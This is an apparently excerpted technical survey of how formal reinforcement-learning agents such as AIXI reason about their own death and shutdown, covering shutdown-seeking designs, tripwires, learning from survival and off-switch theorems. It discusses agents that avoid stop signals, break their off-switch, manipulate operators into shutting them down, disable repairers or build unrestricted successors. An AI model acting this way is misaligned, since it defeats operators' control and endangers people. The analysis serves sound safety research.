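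*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports a test in which a human expert's emergency stop ended the episode but carried no penalty of its own. The policy still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed, because an early end cut it off from all later reward. The paper solves this by treating the stop as a truncation, so that the algorithm still counts the estimated value of the next state. The test is direct evidence that an ordinary learning algorithm can teach an agent to avoid a human's stop signal even without a penalty for being stopped.

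### An agent that destroys itself when it becomes capable

Martin and colleagues suggest using the effect as a tripwire, a safety mechanism that shuts a system down when it shows signs of dangerous capability. Designers of tripwires usually have to specify a condition that the system must not violate, then check and enforce it. Martin and colleagues doubt that any such condition would restrain a sufficiently intelligent agent that wanted to evade it.

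One proposal is to give the agent negative rewards. The agent does its work until it is competent enough to find a way to destroy itself, then does so instead of continuing to improve itself towards superintelligence. The designers don't have to define dangerous competence or test for it, and the agent has no reason to get round the mechanism, because destroying itself ends the negative rewards.

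The expression $aV^\pi+cT^\pi$ shows why such an agent could be useful in the meantime. As long as all its available policies keep it alive equally long, $T^\pi$ is the same for all of them, so the negative constant doesn't change how the agent ranks them. The robot delivers medicine exactly as it would with positive rewards until it has a way to shorten its life.

But that moment depends on how hard it is for the agent to end its own run, which may have little to do with how dangerous it is. A hospital robot beside an open stairwell may be able to end its run on its first day, while a program that can write malicious software but can't affect the computers it runs on may never be able to. The designers would have to make self-destruction roughly as difficult as the capability they fear, which brings back some of the specification work the proposal was meant to avoid.

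Martin and colleagues call the proposal tentative. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. The reward formula doesn't distinguish between the agent erasing its own files and burning down the building to destroy its computer. If the fire would destroy the agent one step sooner, a sufficiently negative constant makes setting the fire the better plan.

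### Shutdown as the only goal

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) develops the idea into a general design. The AI's only final goal is to be shut down, and an "unfriendly environment" keeps it from shutting down too soon. It does useful work because its operators offer shutdown in return.

If the operators are worried about hacking, for instance, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens with a cryptographic code, and give the AI access after it has completed enough tasks. The AI then has to work unless it can crack the code, in which case it opens the safe and switches itself off, and its operators learn that it could hack. In other versions, the operators put the shutdown procedure on a website, to catch an AI that learns to go online, or order the AI not to shut down, to catch one that learns to disobey.

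The first argument is that shutdown is easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing. Designers could define it as the AI's use of computing power falling below a threshold. They could train for it by putting a button in the training environment and giving a large reward for each press. The same goal would suit both an AI that runs a business and one that writes code, since the operators of each could make shutdown depend on a different task.

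Goldstein and Robinson admit that an AI trained this way might come to value the button itself, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button and press it without being switched off. If rewards at successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a single press that gives a reward of 1 and then ends the run has value 1/2, while pressing a disconnected button forever has value 1. They suggest that the negative rewards studied by Martin and colleagues might embed the goal of shutting down more deeply. Under negative rewards, the AI gains nothing by pressing a disconnected button, because the run continues.

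Goldstein and Robinson's second argument concerns what they call entrenchment. Suppose an AI wants to make at least a thousand paperclips and never becomes completely certain that it has done so. After making a million, it can still raise the probability of success slightly by making more or by counting again. It ends up competing with humans for resources long after reaching its goal. An AI that has shut down can't do any of this. They add that an AI could wrongly believe it had made a thousand paperclips, but arguably couldn't wrongly believe it had ceased to exist, since it has to exist to believe anything.

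An AI might still entrench itself before trying to shut down, disempowering humans first in case a failed attempt leads them to prevent the next one. Goldstein and Robinson reply that attacking humans is more likely to get the AI blocked than simply trying to shut down, and that humans who notice the attack can let the AI shut down immediately. This reply is strongest when the AI can easily reach its off-switch. The unfriendly environment is designed to make that difficult, with humans keeping the button in the safe.

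### Forcing humans to press the button

Soares and colleagues had already rejected agents that have an incentive to be shut down, arguing that such agents would manipulate people into shutting them down. Persuasion is the mildest form of this manipulation, but an agent could also cause so much damage that its operators switch it off as fast as they can.

An agent with a different goal has less to gain from such a threat. If an AI that wants money for a factory threatens to blow up a building, its operators may switch it off, and then it gets no factory. A shutdown-seeking AI wants to be switched off, so dangerous behaviour is more likely to get it what it wants when operators reliably stop dangerous systems.

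Goldstein and Robinson present the objection as a possible dilemma in which the AI is either unsafe, because its manipulation hurts people, or useless, because people keep switching it off. They answer that this shows how hard it is to build the right environment, and that the design lets people fail safely and try again. In their example, an AI meant to draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures so that its operators will turn it off. The operators do, then adjust the next version's environment so that the AI gains less from bad behaviour than from good work. One way to do this would be a "slow shutdown", which cuts the AI's computing power until the AI, though still on, can no longer do anything to hasten its end. If misbehaviour leads to a slow shutdown and finished work to a fast one, the AI should prefer to work.

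The slow shutdown is a sensible response to disturbing pictures, but it is less convincing for an AI that has taken control of a chemical plant, because its operators need it to stop at once and may not be able to reduce its computing power gradually. The promise of another try also depends on the first failure doing limited damage. Goldstein and Robinson argue that a decisive objection would have to show that an effective unfriendly environment is impossible to build. They think this would be hard to show, but leave open that building one might be impossible when the agent is superintelligent.

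### Staying off

A shutdown-seeking agent may also care about what its operators do after they switch it off. A pause leaves no gap in the history, so an agent with negative rewards gains nothing from being switched off overnight if the operators restart it in the morning.

Suppose every percept carries a reward of −1, the weights are again 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the agent presses its off-button whenever it is running. After each press, the operators restart it with probability $q$. Its value $V$ then satisfies

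$$V=q\left(-\tfrac12+\tfrac12V\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=-\frac{q}{2-q}.$$

Never pressing the button has value −1. Pressing it has value −0.82 if $q$ is 0.9 and −0.05 if $q$ is 0.1. So if the operators usually restart the agent, most of what it can gain comes from preventing the restart. It might try to do this by wrecking its hardware instead of pressing the button, or by disabling the people who could repair it.

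Goldstein and Robinson expect trouble mainly from an AI that seeks temporary rather than permanent shutdown, especially if it also has a second goal such as making paperclips. Such an AI might set up defences to stop humans from permanently disabling it while it is off. Goldstein and Robinson think an AI seeking permanent shutdown may have less reason to entrench itself, though the calculation above suggests the opposite when a restart is likely. They acknowledge that an AI with access to a bomb might kill many people along with itself, and that an AI that regarded all its copies as itself might try to destroy the world to make sure none of them kept running.

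An agent might also build other agents to help it earn its shutdown, and these might not want to be shut down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the agent would face the same difficulties as human designers and would therefore give its helpers a safe goal, probably shutdown. This is plausible for helpers that could interfere with the agent's own plan. But an agent whose only goal is its own shutdown has no reason to prevent a helper from becoming dangerous after that shutdown.

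### How useful such an agent would be

The design needs an AI that is capable enough to do valuable work but can't reach the button without permission. An AI that is too capable shuts down immediately. Goldstein and Robinson accept this and regard it as useful information, because it shows that the environment's designers were not yet good enough at designing it. They also consider whether the design encourages an AI to develop the abilities its operators fear, since those abilities would let it reach the button. They doubt that it does so more than other goals, because hacking and similar skills help with almost any goal, and they expect a shutdown-seeking AI to use them only to shut down.

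Goldstein and Robinson call the lost work a safety tax. If the tax is high, some companies will build more profitable systems without the safeguard. They therefore suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs during development to test a company's process for building AIs, then using the tested process to build AIs with ordinary goals for release. This avoids the tax, but the released systems lack the tripwire. It also doesn't catch an AI that behaves well during testing in order to be released, a problem they say their proposal does little to solve.

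Goldstein and Robinson also concede that a shutdown-seeking AI may not be corrigible. It might resist operators who tried to replace its goal, because it would be less likely to shut down without that goal. They accept this because they think an AI can be safe without letting people change its goals, as long as it lets them turn it off.

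## What a learning agent can come to believe about its own death

AI-mu knows the true environment, so it knows its risk of dying at every step, whereas AIXI has to estimate that risk. Its estimate is the semimeasure loss of its mixture, $L_\xi(h,a_t)$, which is the average loss across its candidate environments, weighted by its current belief in each. Martin and colleagues prove that this estimate tends to zero on the path the agent actually takes, whether or not the environment is dangerous.

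### Learning from survival

An environment is safe if its loss is zero after every history and action, and risky otherwise. If the true environment $\mu$ is safe and computable, AIXI's estimated risk of death tends to zero with probability 1, whatever actions it takes (Theorem 9). The proof uses a standard result that the mixture's forecasts approach the true probabilities along the agent's history. The true probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of the forecasts tends to 1 and the estimated loss tends to zero.

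A risky environment $\mu$ is harder to learn about because it has a riskless counterpart, its Solomonoff normalisation $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, in which a percept always arrives. Martin and colleagues assume that the agent's candidate environments include both. They consider this a mild assumption for AIXI because its class of environments is so broad.

The twin's probability for a percept is $\mu$'s probability divided by $1-L_\mu$, so for any percept that arrives

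$$\frac{\mu(e_t\mid h,a_t)}{\mu_{\text{norm}}(e_t\mid h,a_t)}=1-L_\mu(h,a_t).$$

Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability it gave to that percept. If the losses in $\mu$ at the first $n$ steps are $L_1,\ldots,L_n$, the odds of $\mu$ against its twin after those steps are

$$\frac{w_\mu}{w_{\text{norm}}}\,(1-L_1)(1-L_2)\cdots(1-L_n),$$

where $w_\mu/w_{\text{norm}}$ is the ratio of their starting weights. No factor exceeds 1, so the odds never rise, and they fall each time the agent survives a step that carried some risk. This is Theorem 10.

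Suppose the hospital robot works in a loading bay where it has a 10 percent chance of being destroyed at each step. It considers only $\mu$ and the twin, and starts with even odds. If it survives 20 steps, the odds of $\mu$ against the twin fall to $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12. Its belief in $\mu$ is then $0.12/1.12$, or about 11 percent, so it estimates its risk at the next step as about 1.1 percent.

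| Steps survived | Odds of $\mu$ against its twin | Estimated risk at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 2.6% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.05% |

The true risk stays at 10 percent, but how fast the robot's estimate of it falls depends on the robot's starting beliefs. If the twin takes 10 more bits to specify than $\mu$, then AIXI initially gives $\mu$ 1,024 times as much weight as the twin, and the robot has to survive 66 steps before the two have equal weight. If the robot starts with a uniform prior over all constant risks from 0 to 1, its estimate after surviving $n$ steps is $1/(n+2)$, which is still 4.5 percent after 20 steps.

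The odds do not depend on which percepts arrive, because $\mu$ and its twin differ only in whether the observer itself survives. Even if the robot spent all 20 steps watching lorries crush other robots, the odds would still be 0.12. Within this pair of hypotheses, only a low starting weight for the twin would keep the robot cautious.

Theorem 11 shows that if $\mu$ is computable and risky, AIXI's forecasts converge to the twin's, and its estimated risk of death tends to zero with probability 1. Martin and colleagues note that the proof depends on AIXI's prior and doesn't extend to AI-xi in general. For example, an AI-xi with $\mu$ as its only candidate would estimate the risk in the loading bay at 10 percent for as long as it lived.

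### What "with probability 1" covers

If the run has a 10 percent chance of ending at each step, the chance of surviving forever is zero, so it is unclear what a theorem about the limit implies for the loading bay. Wyeth and Hutter help answer this by proving that, when a missing percept means the end of the run, a semimeasure determines exactly one probability measure over finite and infinite histories together. In the loading bay, the probability that a run ends after exactly $n$ percepts is $0.9^n\times 0.1$. These probabilities add up to 1, so the infinite histories together have probability zero.

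Only an infinite history can have a limit as $t\to\infty$. In the loading bay, infinite histories have probability zero, so any exceptions among them do too. The limit result therefore holds "with probability 1", but it gives no information about any robot that could exist there.

The proof goes further than the statement by showing that, if the percepts came from the twin, the total expected squared difference between AIXI's forecasts and the twin's would have a finite bound of $\ln 2\cdot K(\mu_{\text{norm}})$. We can therefore read the theorem as a claim about what the estimate would do if the robot kept surviving. Theorem 10 doesn't need that condition, because it holds on every finite history.

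In some risky environments, an agent has a positive probability of living forever. If the risks of death at successive steps are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, that probability is 1/2. But the true risk there also tends to zero, so AIXI's estimate is right in the limit. In general, the product of the survival probabilities can stay above zero only if the risks add up to a finite total, which requires them to shrink to zero. Theorem 11 therefore never describes an agent that has a positive probability of living forever while permanently underestimating a substantial risk. The errors occur in finite lives, such as those of the 12 percent of robots that last 20 steps in the loading bay and then estimate their risk at 1.1 percent.

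### Whether the survivors are making a mistake

Suppose 1,000 robots work in the loading bay and 1,000 work in its riskless twin, and no robot knows which group it belongs to. After 20 steps, about 122 of the first group and all of the second are still running. About 11 percent of the survivors are in the loading bay, which matches the probability each survivor assigns to being there, so the updating is correct. If all 2,000 robots work in the loading bay, about 243 survive and every one of them underestimates its risk. The error is then in the prior, under which each robot had a 50 percent chance of being in the riskless twin when none of them was.

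A Bayesian agent can usually recover from a poor prior because contrary evidence accumulates. Here, the only event that would favour $\mu$ over its twin is the agent's death, and the agent can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, since AIXI experiences only the histories in which it stays alive. Adding an explicit death percept would not help much, because a robot that received it would know at once that the twin was false, but nothing it did afterwards would matter.

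There is a similar dispute about human survival. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that estimates based on observed frequencies systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that would have destroyed the observers, such as large asteroid impacts. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes that the historical record is biased in this way, arguing that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, not on evidence we could never have had. Among the robots, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom are right about survivors of a known 10 percent risk, whose estimates are too low, and Thomas is right about survivors drawn from a population that matches their prior, whose estimates are right on average.

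A participant in the discussion of *Anthropically blind*, an online post on this dispute, proposes keeping ordinary Bayesian updating but avoiding priors that include "anthropic angels", hypotheses in which something keeps saving the observer. The riskless twin is close to such a hypothesis, since it is $\mu$ with every death removed. A designer could leave it out of a short list of candidates, but leaving it out of AIXI's class would mean giving up the requirement that the class contain every lower semicomputable environment. AIXI does assign a probability to its own death and ranks actions accordingly, though it never gets to observe that this probability was too low. The same participant's claim that Solomonoff induction is incapable of reasoning about its own death is therefore too strong.

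### The cliff

Martin and colleagues also give an example in which the agent does not come to think itself immortal. An agent stands at a cliff with two actions. Action $a$ keeps it alive with certainty and returns the same percept $e$ each time. Action $a'$ is to jump, which is certain death. They say that AIXI will never jump, so its history is $aeaeae\ldots$ and the loss on that path is always zero. Each factor in the odds is 1, and the odds never move. If AIXI starts out thinking that a jump has a 50 percent chance of killing it, it still thinks so after a million steps. (Normalisation doesn't fully define the twin here, because a certain death leaves no percept probabilities to rescale. We have to stipulate what follows a jump in the twin.)

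AIXI can therefore become certain that it will go on living while still believing that it would die if it acted differently. According to Martin and colleagues, it becomes sure of its immortality only by taking risks and surviving. Even surviving a risk may not be enough. If a robot survives in the loading bay, a candidate environment where the loading bay is harmless but the cliff is deadly fits its experience as well as the twin does, so that environment keeps its share of the robot's belief.

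The assumption that AIXI never jumps also needs support. Theorem 7 guarantees it for AI-mu, which knows that the fall is fatal, but AIXI avoids jumping only if its prior makes jumping look worse than walking. *The Problem with AIXI*, an online essay, discusses whether training could teach it to avoid the fall. Trainers could punish the agent for going near a cliff, which would work if its job were to cure cancer. An agent that rescues climbers is harder to train because it has to work at the edge, where one wrong movement can kill it with no warning to learn from.

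### Agents that try everything

An agent could find out what happens after a jump by jumping. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens to an agent that explores enough to be sure of eventually acting well. The paper uses two standards from earlier work by Tor Lattimore and Hutter. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between the best value available from its current history and the value of its own policy tends to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of that gap over all steps so far tends to zero.

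In the example, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. An agent that takes the worse action at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the better one otherwise, meets the weak standard because its mistakes become rarer, but fails the strong one because it never stops making them.

Both standards measure the agent against what it can still achieve from its current state, so they are easier to meet than they sound. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points out that an agent that has entered Hell counts as successful under this kind of standard, since no other action there would do better.

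Cohen and colleagues show that meeting either standard is still dangerous. Their theorem concerns any event $E$. They call $E$ accessible infinitely often if

- some situation that a program can recognise keeps recurring forever, and
- some fixed, computable plan, followed for a fixed number of steps from that situation, has at least a probability $\varepsilon>0$ of causing $E$.

For example, if the robot keeps passing an open lift shaft, driving forward would have a good chance of destroying it each time. When no such situation and plan exist, $E$ has become inaccessible.

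If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 either the event $E$ happens or $E$ becomes inaccessible. For weakly optimal agents, this theorem also requires the situation to recur with a positive long-run frequency. In both cases it requires a "No Heaven" assumption, meaning that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1. An agent that already had the maximum value would have no reason to explore.

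To apply this to death, let $E$ be the agent's destruction. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave the definition of destruction open. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, that percepts no longer depend on the agent's actions, or whatever a person who read the history would call destruction. They call the agent incapacitated if its destruction has become inaccessible. The word suits a robot, which would have to lose most of its abilities before it became unable to destroy itself, but they concede that it doesn't suit a chess program.

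The proof shows that a strongly optimal agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose the robot keeps passing the lift shaft but drives into it only five times, surviving each time, and never again. Another computable environment, also consistent with the robot's history, is identical to the real one until the sixth attempt, after which every reward is 1. In that environment, the robot could obtain a value of 1 every time it passes the shaft, but under the No Heaven assumption its actual value stays below 1 by a fixed margin. The robot is therefore not optimal there, which contradicts the definition of strong optimality, so it must keep driving into the shaft. If each attempt has at least an $\varepsilon$ chance of destroying it, its probability of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 percent, that is under 1 percent after 500 attempts.

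The proof assumes that the agent must perform well in every computable environment, including one where the sixth fall leads to paradise. A designer can avoid the result by demanding less, but then has to decide in advance which possibilities the agent may ignore. The theorem also doesn't specify when the agent's end will come, and it could be long after the agent's useful life. But according to Cohen and colleagues, the conclusion holds for every asymptotically optimal agent designed so far, even without the No Heaven assumption. One of these agents uses Thompson sampling. It repeatedly picks a candidate environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were the true one.

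### Giving up exploration, or leaving it to a mentor

AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a smaller Bayesian agent. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets no reward, it becomes 99 percent sure that the action never gives one. Another attempt then has a value of at most about 0.46, so the agent returns to action 0 permanently. If action 1 starts giving rewards at step 101, the agent never finds out and gets only half of the possible reward at every later step.

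Cohen and colleagues find this behaviour reasonable, given what happens to agents that keep exploring. But this behaviour doesn't guarantee safety. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that whether AIXI avoids traps depends on its prior.

The other reply is to let someone else explore. Cohen and colleagues design an agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Its prior contains finite uncertainty, so this probability tends to zero. If the agent's effective planning horizon is bounded, its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. They tested an approximation in a simulated 100-cell grid, where each cell had a 20 percent chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee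 outperformed the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and handed over control in about 7 percent of steps. The test was small and relied on the mentor knowing every danger. Even in theory, Mentee is safe only while the mentor is exploring, and it may still destroy itself by acting on a wrong belief.

Ebtekar and Cohen add protection for the rest of the time. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent considers it possible that a reward could be as low as $-L$, for some large $L$. Its universal prior always includes environments in which some new, easily described event is followed by a reward of $-L$ forever. If the agent gives this outcome a probability $p$, its value is at most $1-(L+1)p$. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value is −1 or lower. With $L=999$, a probability of 0.2 percent is enough to trigger this. One variant assigns $-L$ to missing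 percepts instead, which makes death by far the worst outcome the agent can imagine.

They prove that, if $L$ is large enough, the reward-maximising part of the agent is never the first to trigger an event that a short program can recognise. The required $L$ doubles with each additional bit in that program. They also prove that, at almost every step, the agent performs at least about as well as its best mentor, and that it calls on its mentors less and less often. But it can't tell good novelties from bad ones, so it also avoids new successes that its mentors could never achieve. Like AIXI, it is uncomputable.

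### Learning about an off-switch

Shutdown differs from a cliff because other people decide when it happens, but the agent learns just as little from a permanent shutdown. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance at each step that the operators will switch the robot off for good. If the robot starts with the same beliefs as in the loading bay, after 20 steps it puts the risk at 1.1 percent. It now has little reason to interfere with the switch, which is what the operators want, but only because it underestimates how likely they are to use it.

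The same kind of learning works against the operators when an agent wants to be shut down. An agent might have a button that works half the time, but start with even odds that the button can never end its run. After five failed presses, it would put the odds that the button works at all at 1 to 32. The agent then has a reason to look for another way to end its run, even though its next press still has a 50 percent chance of success.

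Like the agent at the cliff, an agent that avoids everything that might provoke a shutdown keeps whatever belief about the switch its prior gave it. Operators might try to correct that belief by switching the agent off and restarting it, but then it learns about pauses or interruptions, the only kind of stop a universal agent could learn from experience to tolerate. After 50 restarts, it has good evidence that the next press will also be followed by a restart, even if the operators intend that press to be the last.

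Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to any event, so $E$ can also be the agent breaking its own off-switch. If the No Heaven assumption holds, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either break the switch or lose every recognisable opportunity to do so. The agent doesn't need to prefer staying on, because it has to try breaking the switch just as it has to try everything else. A mentor who leaves the switch alone removes this reason for trying. In Ebtekar and Cohen's design, a large enough $L$ also prevents the reward-maximising part from being the first to break it, provided a short program can recognise the act from the history. They warn, however, that the agent might build a successor without these restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop by taking control of the original agent.

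## Objections to the definition: ignorance, bodies and copies

All the results so far treat missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the semimeasure loss of an agent's beliefs tends to match its chance of dying.

### A world that ends or a predictor that fails

Suppose one of the hospital robot's candidate programs predicts every percept correctly for 500 steps and then enters an endless loop. The semimeasure loss is the same whether the program describes a world that ends at step 501 or was a good predictor that broke, as a weather model can crash without any change in the weather.

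Under the death interpretation, each program is a literal hypothesis about how percepts arise. Under the other interpretation, the mixture is only an effective way of pooling predictions, and nobody has to believe any of the programs is true. The missing probability then measures how much of the pool has stopped making predictions.

This objection doesn't affect the results about AI-mu, because if the true environment returns no further percept, the run has ended. It does apply to AIXI, whose estimated loss $L_\xi$ may come largely from programs that got stuck for reasons unrelated to dangers such as lift shafts. Wyeth and Hutter discuss several ways to assign value to this loss, which lead to different choices.

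### Giving ended histories a utility

If missing probability means death, the designer has to decide how good it is for a history to stop at each point. Wyeth and Hutter let a utility function $u$ assign a number to every finite and infinite history. If $P$ is the probability measure that the semimeasure determines over both kinds, the value of a policy is

$$V=\sum_{h\ \text{finite}}P(h)\,u(h)+\int_{\text{infinite histories}}u\,dP,$$

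where $P(h)$ is the probability that the run ends exactly after $h$. The usual value function is the case in which $u(h)$ is the discounted sum of the rewards in $h$. A designer could instead give a high utility to histories that end just after an operator's request and a low one to histories that end at the bottom of a lift shaft. Environments wouldn't need to supply rewards at all.

The function does have to be continuous, so events far in the future make very little difference to its value. Wyeth and Hutter show why continuity is needed with an agent that receives an undiscounted reward of $1-1/t$ for first taking a certain action at step $t$. Waiting one more step always gives a higher reward, but waiting forever gives none, so no policy is best.

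Continuity also limits how a designer can penalise death. A fixed penalty of 10 for ending at any time violates continuity, because a run that ended after a million steps would still be worth 10 less than one that was identical up to that point and never ended. A penalty that shrinks towards zero for later deaths satisfies it.

### Assuming the worst

Wyeth and Hutter instead treat the missing probability as total ignorance. The semimeasure $\nu$ then stands for the set of all probability measures $p$ that give each event at least as much probability as $\nu$ does. They call this set the core of $\nu$. Each measure in the core assigns the probability missing after a string to infinite continuations of that string, but the agent has no idea which ones.

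The semimeasure from the first section gives the strings 0 and 1 a probability of 1/4 each and assigns the remaining 1/2 to neither. The probability that the first symbol is 1 could then be anything from 1/4 to 3/4.

A cautious agent can value a policy by its expected utility under the least favourable measure in the set. The Choquet integral, a generalisation of expected value to probabilities that don't add up, gives this number. For a non-negative utility it is

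$$\oint u\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(u\ge b)\,db=\min_{p\,\in\,\mathrm{Core}(\nu)}\int u\,dp.$$

For each level $b$, the middle expression takes the probability guaranteed by $\nu$ that the utility is at least $b$, then adds these probabilities up over all levels. A bet that pays 1 if the first symbol is 1 is worth 1/4, because $\nu$ guarantees that outcome a probability of only 1/4. The opposite bet is also worth 1/4. Holding both bets guarantees a payoff of 1, so the pair is worth 1, twice the sum of their separate values.

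Theorem 11 of the paper shows that the worst-case value equals the usual value if the possible rewards form a finite set that contains 0 and no negative numbers. The least favourable continuation is then a reward of 0 forever, which Martin and colleagues had already shown is worth the same as death. An agent that expects to die with probability 20 percent therefore makes the same choices as one that has no idea what happens in 20 percent of cases and assumes the worst, so their behaviour gives no evidence about which interpretation is right.

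The two rules separate in the perilous environment, where the rewards are 1 and 2 and the set contains no 0. Wyeth and Hutter note that the worst-case value of always choosing the dangerous action is higher than its usual value, but give no figure. At step $t$ the agent has survived to collect 2 with probability $2^{-t}$. Otherwise the rule fills the gap with the lowest reward in the set, which is 1:

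$$\sum_{t\ge1}2^{-t}\left(2^{-t}\cdot2+(1-2^{-t})\cdot1\right)=1+\tfrac13=\tfrac43.$$

The safe policy is still worth 1, so the agent now prefers the dangerous one.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 (safe) | Always action 2 (dangerous) |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignorance, renormalised | 1 | 2 |

The last row uses Solomonoff normalisation, which makes the dangerous action appear to return 2 every time. If a missing percept in this environment really means death, the agents in the last two rows are mistaken and will receive 2/3 on average.

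Under the worst-case rule, adding a constant $c$ to the rewards also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, because the worst continuation rises by $c$ too and every policy gains exactly $c$. An agent that receives only negative rewards no longer has a reason to seek death, because an action that is certain to stop all percepts gets the lowest possible value. The tripwire that Martin and colleagues proposed would therefore not work with such an agent.

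The result depends instead on the lowest reward in the designer's list, even if no environment ever gives it. Adding an unused reward of 0 to the perilous environment lowers the dangerous policy's value back to 2/3, and adding an unused −3 lowers it to −4/3. The Ebtekar and Cohen variant that assigns $-L$ to missing percepts makes an agent cautious in much the same way.

### What a computer can approximate

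Wyeth and Hutter also found that the worst-case value can be easier to compute. Their Theorem 16 covers non-negative, continuous utilities that are lower semicomputable, which means a computer can approximate them with rising estimates that never overshoot. If the probabilities of histories are also lower semicomputable, then so is the policy's worst-case value. The same holds for the best value any policy can achieve when the environment is lower semicomputable.

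To see why, suppose the computer starts its estimate with all the probability on the worst case. Each time it finds that another program prints a further percept, some of that probability moves to an outcome that is at least as good, so the estimate never falls. But under the death interpretation with negative rewards, the further percept may carry a penalty not yet included in the estimate, so the estimate can fall.

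Wyeth and Hutter say that their theorem doesn't directly improve on existing methods for approximating AIXI, which need only an estimate that eventually settles down. The theorem may help to show that AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on program length and computing time, converges to AIXI.

They describe their analysis as exploratory and concede that ignorance does not in itself justify pessimism. They suggest that a well-justified normalisation might be better, but know of no canonical one. The ignorance interpretation therefore does not determine the value of the gap, and somebody still has to choose a rule for it, as Martin and colleagues chose a reward for death.

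### The anvil

Even if missing probability does mean death, AIXI may connect it with the wrong events. *The Problem with AIXI*, a 2014 dialogue by Rob Bensinger, raises this concern in a debate between Bensinger and Xia, an imaginary defender of AIXI.

If engineers built an approximation of AIXI, the computer running it would be a physical object that its candidate programs could describe. But AIXI's equation assumes that its later actions will come from the same calculation, applied to a complete history. Bensinger argues that such an agent could learn every fact about its own computer and still not expect an anvil dropped on it to affect its thinking. He calls this outlook Cartesian, after Descartes's division between mind and matter.

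Xia suggests a scanner that reads the agent's own transistors. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's readings but would still assume its memories were intact. Training the agent by punishment fails if the agent notices that a person with a button delivers the punishments, and then tests what happens when that person leaves. It also fails for damage to memory, since the agent may forget both the damage and the lesson.

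Xia also suggests letting AIXI count rewards only up to a fixed date, so that reaching the date is equivalent to dying for the agent. But the programmers choose that date in advance, and an accident could destroy the computer before then. Xia also considers starting the agent in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if anything destroys its body. Bensinger expects this false belief to distort the agent's other judgements, or else to disappear once the agent finds out how the trick worked.

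The reply most relevant to the formal definition is that AIXI could consider programs that halt, or programs that print a special death symbol forever. Bensinger accepts that designers could add these programs, but argues that they would start with too little weight. A program that prints ordinary percepts and stops when the anvil falls needs an extra instruction that a program that keeps printing does not, and an agent that has never experienced its own destruction has no evidence to offset the lower starting weight.

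Suppose the extra instruction takes 20 bits. AIXI then considers death about a millionth as likely as survival. Since values lie between 0 and 1, it would drop the anvil on itself for any expected gain above about a millionth.

On this argument, AIXI can represent its death but gives it the wrong probability. In a later comment on the dialogue, Cole Wyeth pointed out that a program that stops producing output could sometimes be the most plausible hypothesis. Whether AIXI expects the anvil to end its percepts depends on which programs are shortest. One commenter thought a program that exempts the agent's computer from the laws of physics should be longer than one that treats it like other matter. Another replied that every program has to single out that computer anyway to reproduce the percepts that arrive there.

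AIXI might also expect its percepts to freeze, rather than continue as before or stop. Suppose a short program simulates the hospital and reads the robot's percepts from the voltage on a certain wire. After the anvil falls, the program may be simplest if it keeps reading the same location and returns zero volts every time. AIXI would then expect a frozen percept, which amounts to a death state. It has a reason to keep the anvil away if zero volts stands for a reward of 0, but a reason to drop it if the engineers wired the robot so that zero volts stands for a reward of 1.

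AIXI might also learn from what happens to similar machines. One commenter imagined several approximations of AIXI in a room, each able to read the others' percepts. When an anvil hits one machine, the others receive garbage from it and might conclude that an anvil would do the same to them. A second commenter objected that destroying one machine doesn't stop another's percepts, so the destruction is just one more event to predict. Whether the machines would draw the right conclusion again depends on whether the shortest program treats them all alike.

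Wyeth reported that Hutter, in conversation, expected the anvil problem not to matter in practice. A robot can watch its own hand through its camera and build a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions. This exception weakens the argument, because an anvil would have to hit that part to kill the agent.

Bensinger agreed that his criticism would be badly wrong if AIXI started without a concept of death and eventually acquired one. The results on learning from survival suggest it may not acquire one, because an agent that survives risks becomes more confident that it will live. But they don't rule out that AIXI could infer the danger from other evidence, and Bensinger doesn't prove that it couldn't.

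### A world that continues without the agent

In the comments, Bensinger adds that a halting program describes everything ending at once, which is not really a prediction of a world without the agent. The distinction makes no difference to a reward maximiser, because its value formula contains nothing after its last percept.

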